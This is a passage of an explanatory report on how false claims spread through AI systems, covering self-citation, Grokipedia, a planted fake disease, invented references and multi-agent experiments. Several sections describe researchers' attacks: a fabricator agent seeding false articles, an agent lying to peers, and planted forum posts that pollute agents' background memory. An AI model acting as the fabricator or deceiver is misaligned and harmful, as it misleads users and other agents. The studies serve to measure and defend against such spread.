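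Collapse could begin with a single article. When GPT-5.2 Chat answered comparison questions, the collapse rate was 3% before the first swap and 22.8% after it. In the most realistic version, the researchers added the new articles to a searchable pool, where they competed with the originals, and about three-quarters of simulations still collapsed. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no such articles.

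The likely reason is that models cited articles based on their own answers far more than other pages. In the second round of one experiment, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, 9.4% of the other AI-generated pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Its own articles answered the question more directly and were better organised, so Druck and Smith adjusted for quality, using GPT-5.2 to score every page on eight measures. After that adjustment, being based on the model's own answer still raised a page's chance of citation by about 26 percentage points, while being AI-generated made no significant difference by itself.

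The experiment does not establish what the model was responding to. It might have been the articles' style, or that each article gave the conclusion the model would have reached again from similar pages. A judge model from the same family as the answering model may also miss differences in quality that people would notice.

The study's main limit as evidence on whether errors pass between systems is that each model retrieved only its own articles. Druck and Smith leave testing whether one model cites another's articles to future work. Other AI-generated pages had no advantage, which counts, if anything, against the idea that chatbots favour machine text in general. If models favour only their own output, an error could circulate more easily within one company's products than between those of rival companies.

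The researchers also left out factual questions. These have one correct answer, so identical answers would not indicate a problem. A chatbot that always recommends the same five restaurants has become less useful without saying anything false, so the simulations do not test whether false statements survive. They also included no new human-written pages, and the researchers do not know how often real chatbots retrieve articles based on their own answers.

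Druck and Smith's search-marketing firm has a commercial interest in which pages chatbots cite, but they have published their raw data, so others can check the counts. Their result is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce its own choices through the web, but weak evidence that rumours pass from one company's chatbot to another's. The generative engine optimisation services that sold the Apollo-9 tracker could supply the articles needed for a chatbot to reinforce its choices.

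### Three models and one shared store

In *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), Wang, Pang and colleagues let models from different companies read one another's text. Their simulation, which Druck and Smith cite as a forerunner, used small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models shared a store of text that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrency: seven positive, seven neutral and six negative.

In each round, each of the three models wrote 40 sentences about the future of Bitcoin, reading a random half of the store before each one. One of each model's 40 sentences then went into the store, so after *t* rounds the machine-written share was 3*t*/(20 + 3*t*). This share was 60% after ten rounds and 90% after sixty.

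The team measured how far the models differed by turning each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, averaging the lists for each model and calculating the distances between the averages. The combined distance fell from over 20 to about 5 in sixty rounds. In the sample answers from the start, Llama predicted a stable price of around $30,000, DeepSeek's model mentioned adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new kinds of digital currency. By the end, all three gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base and regulatory decisions, with a warning about volatility and security.

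Some of this convergence may have come from the growing number of posts rather than from copying. Each model read half of the store, which was about ten posts in the first round and nearly a hundred in the last. Summaries of a hundred posts on one subject tend to resemble each other whoever wrote the posts. A comparison run in which people wrote the posts added to the store would show how much of the effect came from machine-written ones.

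The simulation also did not rank posts. The models read them at random, so a post's quality did not affect whether it was read, and no new human posts arrived to dilute the models' output. Wang and colleagues present the simulation as a cheap way to study model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on model output, but they did not retrain the models.

Even so, the final answers are worded so similarly that the models probably picked up phrases from one another through the store. This supports one part of the rumour-mill view, that influence can cross between companies' models without direct contact. It is weaker evidence that false claims spread this way, because the question asked for an opinion and the researchers did not plant a falsehood and track it. In the sample answers, the specific claim about a $30,000 price was gone by the last round, leaving only general statements.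 A false accusation against a named person consists of specific details, which this kind of convergence might remove.

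## How encyclopedias and paper archives relay errors

Wikipedia and archives of research papers are real counterparts to the shared store of Bitcoin posts in that simulation. Developers train most language models on Wikipedia, and chatbots with web search often cite it. AI systems use paper archives in a similar way for scientific questions. An error in either source can spread to many AI systems.

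A shared source also makes an error look better supported than it is. Suppose three pages each have a 5% chance of being wrong about some fact. If their writers checked it separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three copied it from the same encyclopedia, the chance is still 1 in 20. A reader who sees only that the pages agree cannot tell which happened, and neither can a model with the three pages in its context window.

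### An encyclopedia written by a language model

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles come from xAI's language model, Grok. Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, but Fortune (2025) noticed that many of the new articles credited Wikipedia at the end. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of the 885,279 articles within three days of the launch. They found that 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's licence allows this.

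Grokipedia also contained Wikipedia text without crediting it. For example, both encyclopedias' articles on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal include the phrase "Commissioned on 1996". Two writers working independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake in otherwise identical sentences, so this is good evidence that Grokipedia repeats Wikipedia's errors. Grokipedia sometimes left out Wikipedia's references too. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that Grokipedia's article "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had none of its 22 references.

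Where Grok wrote more freely, it used worse sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times. Triedman does contract work for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation, and the blacklist is Wikipedia's own, but separate ratings of website reliability gave a similar result.

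Later studies have tried to measure accuracy directly. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) took 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia topics. A language model extracted up to ten claims from the Grokipedia article on each topic and checked them against reference sources. It classed 79.1% of the claims as true and 1.8% as false, and could not settle the rest. The researchers' own test encyclopedia, which a model wrote without looking anything up, did somewhat better, with 86.0% true and 0.8% false.

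At an error rate of 1.8%, an article with a hundred checkable claims would contain about two false ones. But heavily edited topics are well documented, and Grokipedia probably does worse on obscure ones. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, checked the two articles under his own name. One merged his life with that of another Bill Adair, a baseball player and manager who died in 2002. The other was about the right man but had 32 errors in 5,600 words. Both were labelled as fact-checked by Grok.

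Adair judged that only seven of those 32 errors were pure inventions by Grok, including an award from Manhattan College. One article cannot establish a general rate, but it suggests that many of Grokipedia's errors come from misreading or mixing up real sources. Such misreadings and mix-ups are harder to spot than pure inventions because a reader who follows the reference finds a real page about a real person.

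*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that four language models rated articles about members of governments for neutrality and classed more of Grokipedia's articles than Wikipedia's as biased. These ratings are other models' judgements of slant and do not measure how many statements are false.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026, the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, mostly on obscure topics. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives two of these topics: the Iranian government's links to the telephone company MTN-Irancell, and the British historian Richard Evans, who was an expert witness in the Holocaust denier David Irving's libel case. The answer about Evans repeated a claim that the Guardian had already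 debunked.

ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, two subjects on which the press had widely reported Grokipedia's errors. The data-void explanation predicts this pattern. OpenAI told the Guardian that the model searches "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies filters against links associated with severe harm. Those filters are presumably not meant to catch an inaccurate paragraph about a historian.

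The citations show that a model from one company took text from a page that another company's model had written. They don't establish where the false claim about Evans began. Grok may have invented it, misread a source or copied a mistake that a person had published. In the last case, the claim would have passed through two AI systems without originating in either.

Anthropic's Claude has also cited Grokipedia in some answers, and Storyboard18 reports that the marketing-software firm Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot and two from Perplexity. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that some ChatGPT answers seemed to draw on Grokipedia without listing it, in which case citation counts are too low. But this is inferred from the answers' content, and so much of Grokipedia's text resembles Wikipedia's that an answer's similarity to Grokipedia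 is weak evidence that ChatGPT used it.

Grokipedia is still a small source. Another marketing firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at one or two in every 10,000. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in Ahrefs' collection of AI answers, against 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. An error in Wikipedia therefore has far more opportunities to spread than one in Grokipedia.

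AI systems cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia, but Ahrefs estimates that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to those visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Few people read the pages that the chatbots were using, so few could notice a mistake and ask for a correction. Grokipedia stopped updating for several months of 2026 anyway.

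Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a surge in Grokipedia's Google rankings, followed by a steep decline that began early that year. Its visibility in Google's AI products and ChatGPT rose and fell in the same way. Peec, a company that sells data on AI search, attributes the parallel to the chatbots' reliance on Google's results. The simultaneous fall is documented, but Peec's explanation is a plausible inference.

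If Peec is right, one search company's decision about one site can protect the users of several rival chatbots, which supports the view that filtering limits the spread of errors.

### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into a language model. She and her team made up a disease, bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids from too much screen time. People devised and planted the falsehood, so the case is an example of AI systems relaying a claim rather than inventing one.

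In early 2024 the team began publishing two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 Nature investigation, lists some of the clues the team left for readers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The papers acknowledged support from the Galactic Triad and colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was entirely made up. The full title of *Bixonimania* (2024) includes the phrase "r-BS design". A less obvious clue is that its abstract gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

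By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and a search for that name could have found little except the team's own pages. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she entered only symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania appeared after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

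The April answers probably relied on retrieval, because they came at most a few months after the first blog post, which is likely too soon for the training route. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the test with training in mind, however, and some commentators have described it as a case of poisoned training data. The preprint with the colour mistake went online on 6 May, so the April answers must have come from the blog posts or the other preprint.

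A paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that Springer Nature publishes, then cited the preprints as genuine and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its authors were three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* on the nursing site Nurse.org. Cureus retracted the paper after Nature asked about it, according to the newsletter AI Central. The site that hosted the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues withdrew it for fabricated content on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

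Direct evidence shows that the team planted the claim, that three companies' chatbots repeated it and that a journal article cited it. Two further links are inferences. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that the researchers who published in Cureus used AI tools to compile references they had not read. That would explain how they missed the mention of the Starship Enterprise, but people cited papers without reading them long before chatbots existed. She also believes that the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as better established, because a peer-reviewed source now named it. One would expect a search tool to behave this way, but confirming it would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the article.

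If both inferences are right, an AI tool led researchers to a false claim, the researchers published it in a journal, and other AI systems then picked up the published version. By publishing the claim, the researchers would have made it more convincing instead of stopping its spread.

### References to papers that do not exist

The bixonimania preprints existed, but language models also produce references to papers that nobody wrote, with plausible titles, authors and journals. Some of these references end up in published research. Unlike most false statements, an invented reference is fairly easy to check, so researchers can count these errors across millions of papers.

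In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each reference's title in two large databases of scholarly works, used a language model to set aside references to things like news articles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references to real works also fail this search, for example because the title is garbled. The team therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots were in wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

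| Archive | What it holds | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law and humanities preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these four archives added 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and a famous name presumably makes readers less likely to check a reference.

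In a second audit, published in The Lancet, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched the open-access part of PubMed Central and found the same trend but a different amount. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) puts the total at 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers over slightly more than three years.

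Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice that total. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Topaz's team counted individual references it could identify as fabricated, so its count will miss doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues inferred their number from a rise in failed searches, so it would also include references that were harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The true figure may well lie between the two, but both teams found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024.

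Existing checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them get past arXiv's moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

An invented reference spreads only if somebody cites it again. Scholarly search engines make this easier because they build some of their entries from reference lists. Once a published paper cites a non-existent work, that work can get its own entry in Google Scholar, and an author or AI tool that looks it up will find an entry that seems to confirm it exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for non-existent works that papers already cite.

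Those entries and the papers that cite them are documented, but it is only an inference that one paper got the reference from another. Two authors could have asked the same chatbot for sources on the same subject and received the same invented reference. Both errors would then have come from the chatbot rather than through the database.

An experiment with ten commercial models suggests that this is unlikely when authors use different chatbots. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) analysed 69,557 citations and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Models seldom invented the same paper, so agreement was a good sign that the paper was real. The result is weaker evidence about two people using the same popular chatbot. Agreement is also informative only while models find their references separately. An invented paper listed in a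 database that they all search could mislead all of them.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues is most likely to miss the invented papers that have spread furthest, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. They acknowledge that the build-up of fake entries may weaken the tools for detecting them.

They also warn that developers train models on these same open archives, so later models will learn today's invented references. They did not measure whether this happens. Going by the experiments on dilution, a reference that appears in only two or three papers would probably have little effect on a model's weights.

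### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Training is a more serious concern for languages with little text. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and people can quickly fill a small one with machine-translated English articles. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. Each edition sets its own rules on machine-written text, but a small one may have too few editors to enforce them.

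For some of these languages, Wikipedia is the largest source of text online. Developers who want a model to handle the language can hardly avoid using it, and there is too little good writing to outweigh the mistakes. A given translator also tends to repeat the same errors, which makes them easier for a model to learn. If half of the articles that use some term came from a translator that always picks the wrong word for it, a model trained mainly on that edition might use the wrong word about half the time. People might then publish that model's translations too, which would make the wrong word even more common in the next model's training data.

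The estimates of how much machine translation these editions contain rest on volunteers' judgement and one magazine's audit. Developers are known to collect text from Wikipedia, but the claim that a particular mistranslation reaches a later model's output is an inference. Researchers could test it by training one model on a small edition and another on the same edition without its machine-translated pages, then asking speakers of the language to compare the results. Many of the errors passed on would be clumsy or ungrammatical wording rather than false claims, although a translator that drops a "not" or confuses two words can make a true sentence false.

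## Do connected agents spread a false claim or outvote it?

Agents that work together send each other text directly, so they can pass on an error without an encyclopedia or a paper archive. To test whether agents repeat or correct an error, researchers give some agents in a group false information and watch what the others do.

### How a peer's statement becomes a premise

Developers connect agents in several ways. One agent's output can become the next one's input, as when a research agent sends notes to a writing agent. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. Software then counts their votes or takes one agent's answer as the group's. Agents can also leave notes in memory. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of agent systems that serve several users, compares private memory, which only its author can read, with a shared store that every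 agent can read and write, and with a hybrid of the two.

The text one agent receives from another usually comes without the evidence behind it. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the receiving agent can treat the statement as a premise, and how repetition by other agents can then look like support. They also describe how an error that one agent stored as an assumption can come back later as apparent confirmation.

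Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a case that follows this pattern in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Six GPT-5.5 agents discussed an invented product, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. One of them, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the band and publish articles about it on a simulated web. In the first round, another agent found one of those articles and answered "uncertain" because no independent source mentioned the band. In the second round, its search returned three articles, one by the fabricator and two by agents that had already accepted the claim. A neighbouring agent had also accepted it. The uncertain agent then accepted the claim and published its own article, although it had found no new evidence.

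### Three agents and a false passage

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent tries to deceive the others but some have read something false. They tested three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on questions about common sense, morality and facts. For each question, a language model wrote false passages that pointed to a wrong answer.

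A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by no more than 6. It made little difference whether the passage read like a rumour, a conspiracy theory or a plain statement.

The team then gave the passage to none, one, two or all of three agents and had them debate each question for up to five turns. With one misinformed agent, the group still did fairly well. To test whether the discussion was responsible, the team had the same model answer each question three separate times, including the passage in as many attempts as there were misinformed agents, and took the majority answer. No text passed between these attempts, so any difference between the two results is due to the discussion.

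Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gets it right 80% of the time without the false passage and 40% of the time with it. Three agents answer independently, and one of them has read the passage. The majority is right if both of the other agents are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if only one of them is right and the misinformed agent is too (0.32 × 0.4 = 0.128). In total, the majority is right 76.8% of the time.

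| Misinformed agents out of three | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 76.8% |
| 2 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 35.2% |

With one misinformed member, the group is right almost twice as often as that member would be alone, because the two uninformed agents can outvote it without correcting it. A group that scored 70% after a debate would do much better than the misinformed agent's 40%, but worse than if the agents had voted without talking. Copies of one model tend to miss the same questions, so they gain less from voting than this example suggests. In the experiment, a vote of three uninformed samples scored within 4 points of a single sample.

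With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote without discussion. On the moral questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points under voting, because the misinformed agent persuaded peers that would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate also used roughly ten times as many tokens.

When two or three agents had read the passage, debate usually helped. It beat the vote without discussion by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end, and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. GLM and GPT-OSS gained on all three kinds of question, while Llama gained on only some and did worse on common sense. Debate probably helped because a misinformed agent sometimes still answers correctly from its weights and can make the others reconsider by arguing for its answer, whereas in a simple vote it would be outvoted. The recovery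 was only partial, and groups in which all three agents had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not.

The misinformed agents were not unusually persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt the other's answer than when it disagreed with an uninformed peer. This comparison slightly understates how persuasive the misinformed agents were, because an uninformed agent that disagrees is usually right, and right answers are easier to accept. But misinformed agents disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed ones, so they had many more chances to change a peer's answer.

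Speaking order mattered more. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Letting the last speaker decide is therefore risky when a minority is misinformed.

Some results suggest that groups resist falsehoods. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions and absent for GLM. Even so, majorities mostly outvoted misinformed agents rather than correcting them. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

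Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, warning that the extra information might be unreliable, recovered part of the lost accuracy. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 when the last speaker decided. Under voting, it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true or absent. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped only in some cases, since the other two often outvoted that agent anyway. An additional agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the list arriving after the agents had stated their answers.

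The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the moral and common-sense questions, passages the judges rejected did between a third and a seventh as much damage to a single agent, so an ordinary false web page would probably have a smaller effect than the passages used in the debates.

### When no agent can answer alone

Outvoting works only if enough agents can find the right answer without the misinformed one. They often can't, because developers give agents access to different files or tools. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 stories in which characters move an object around. Five agents each played one character and knew only what that character had seen. No agent saw every move, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up.

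In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Both report it in the honest version, but in the deceptive version the agent playing Hannah claims that somebody later moved the turnip back to the bottle. The agents read each other's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and answer privately.

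The team ran every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5 agents. A majority of the four agents not in Hannah's position found the true location in 72.50% of the honest runs and 14.17% of the deceptive ones. In about half of the deceptive runs that failed, a majority chose the liar's location, and in the rest the group was unsure or divided.

About 85% of the gap appeared once the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion widened it by another 9 points. The honest witness still testified, but by the end, 70.7% of the statements from the three remaining agents endorsed the liar's location and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

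This may be less credulous than it looks, because Lucas's report that the turnip reached the pantry does not contradict Hannah's claim that it moved again afterwards. An agent that trusts both witnesses will choose the bottle. Of the three kinds of lie in the experiment, invented later moves did the most damage, and groups recovered best when the liar presented a genuine but outdated report as recent. Unlike agents in Becker and colleagues' debates, which could compare a false passage with what they already knew, these agents had nothing to check the lie against.

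In a further test with GPT-5.5, false testimony also misled the group when the agent in Hannah's position lied and then left before the discussion. The other agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when that agent left without testifying. Their success rate was 46.67 percentage points lower when it lied first, close to the result when the liar stayed to argue. The honest agents went on repeating the false testimony to one another.

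Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one also fell. The observers made the groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth. That caution is still useful when acting on a false answer does more harm than having no answer.

### An invented product on a simulated web

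The trial with the Xiaomi band was one of many. Yu, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents develop a "Mandela effect", a false memory that many people share, and they cite the fake Apollo-9 tracker as a motivation. In an earlier benchmark, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), nearly all the agents tested were highly vulnerable to the effect, most of all on ambiguous or specialised subjects.

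The new study used 540 invented claims, ranging from ordinary new products to impossibilities such as a largest prime number. In the main experiments, one fabricator promoted each claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. In each round, every agent searched the simulated web, read its neighbours' messages and its own notes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. Honest agents that accepted the claim published a supporting article, which the others could find in the next round.

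When the team simply asked the models about the claims, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of the honest agents accepted the claims, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The averages were 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. The smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 85.0%, so larger models were not reliably safer. The claims also affected another task, in which the honest agents were asked for recommendations and named the invented item in 13.1% to 75.8% of their answers.

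Most of this effect came from web search rather than from agents talking to each other, so the results support the rumour-mill view less strongly than they seem to. With Qwen3-8B, web search alone produced 85.0% acceptance, conversation alone 27.5%, and all the channels together 84.4%. When the honest agents published nothing, acceptance was still 83.1%. The fabricator's own articles were enough, because the web contained nothing else about the invented item, a situation known as a data void. A single chatbot with a search tool would probably have failed in the same way.

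The team ran those comparisons only on Qwen3-8B, which accepted claims readily. The GPT-5.5 agent in the wristband trial resisted the claim when it had one source but accepted it when it had three, so articles by other agents may matter more for cautious models. The fabricator's ability also seems to matter. When Qwen3-8B promoted the claims to Claude Opus 5 agents, 10.0% of them accepted, compared with 47.2% when the fabricator was also Claude Opus 5. The 10.0% figure comes from a sample of 100 claims.

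To test whether acceptance would last, the team removed the fabricator at round five. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both models tested. The fabricator's articles were still online and the agents still had their notes, so they were reading mostly the same material as before.

Correcting the false claim worked much better than general reminders or labels. Asking agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the genuine background pages as official lowered it to 83.4%. An article refuting the claim, added after the fabricator had left, lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. The reminder to judge independently probably helped less than the warning sentence did in the debates because a sceptical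 agent in a debate could fall back on its own knowledge, while no model knew anything about a product that did not exist.

### How memory keeps a claim in use

Messages normally drop out of the context window when a conversation ends, but a stored note remains, and an agent that took no part in the conversation can retrieve it. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) points out that a system will apply a wrong fact in its memory to every later request until somebody corrects it.

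Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, using six agents that read fictional sources and wrote claims to a shared store. Another copy of the model then answered questions from the store alone. When the store held one false claim and no true one on the subject, the model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of its answers. It could have declined to answer, as it always did when the store was empty.

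A competing true claim helped a lot. The model then gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases, and gave both answers in another 46. But with three or more false entries beside a single true one, it gave only the false answer 42% of the time.

The team also tested whether reading the store made the agents write more falsehoods to it. When Claude Opus 5 agents could no longer read it, they proposed about three-quarters fewer claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Reading the store had made the agents repeat its contents without adding errors, much as the honest agents' articles had added little in the Qwen3-8B trials. In this test, every claim went into the store automatically. If a system admitted only claims that several agents agreed on, the repetition might let in more false ones, but the team did not test that.

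A rule that admitted claims only from authoritative source types did best, keeping false answers to between 6% and 9%. But it depended on accurate labels. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labeled as coming from an official register, the model repeated the claim in 70% of cases.

A stored claim spreads only if another agent reads it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, and every agent checked it at the start, while it was still empty. When the task included one additional clause, nearly all of them checked again after their partner had written something. Without the clause, none did, even though some partners had left entries. Not everything in a store influences the agents that read it. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that a bias involving answer length passed to later agents through stored examples,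 but a bias towards authority did not in any of the 15 controlled runs.

Private memory can also preserve a claim from outside. OpenClaw is a program for running personal AI agents that regularly wake up and check sources such as email and forums. An agent does this in the same session where it talks to its user, who normally doesn't see what it reads in the background. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, built a copy of Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and planted false posts there. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, some promoted a risky financial product, and some cited nonexistent papers.

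OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read the posts in the background. The researchers then asked the agents to save their notes, in more or less explicit terms, and gave them a related task in a new session. The table shows how often the agents saved the false claim and how often it misled them later, when they had no web search.

| Request to save notes | Saved, false post read alone | Misled later | Saved, one false post in 20 | Misled later |
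|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Each figure is based on about 45 runs, so small differences between rows could be chance, but ordinary posts had a clear effect. When 19 of them surrounded the false post, the highest rate at which it misled agents fell from 75.6% to 17.8%, and web search reduced that to 11.1%.

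In a separate test within a single session, approving comments under a post influenced the agents more than a moderator's name on it. That makes manipulation easy, because anyone who can open several accounts can write approving comments. Without web search, an agent with a sceptical persona was misled in 16.7% of cases, compared with 61.1% for an agent with a bold persona.

Once a claim is in an agent's notes, its source can be lost. The agent may later present something it read on a forum as its own knowledge, leaving the user no citation to check. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors could remain in a system's memory without showing in its responses, and that repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the errors that had fed back into later questions.

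### What happens on Moltbook

The real Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and within weeks claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents apparently inventing religions and writing manifestos against humanity. Meta bought the site that March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

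Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concluded that people had driven the overwhelming majority of the viral stories that made Moltbook famous. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts in a steady rhythm, which human prompting disrupts. Li combined this timing evidence with evidence from content, account ownership and network links. By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in its interactions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) avoids claims about where posts came from, because the site verifies accounts imperfectly. A false claim that spreads on Moltbook may therefore have passed from person to person through agents' accounts.

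Studies disagree about how much the agents influence one another. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes research that found agents did not learn from each other. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile early posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. The second finding requires only that agents read the thread they are answering, so it does not show that they retain its claims afterward. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites work that found far less reciprocal contact than on Reddit or Bluesky, which suggests that agents mostly broadcast.

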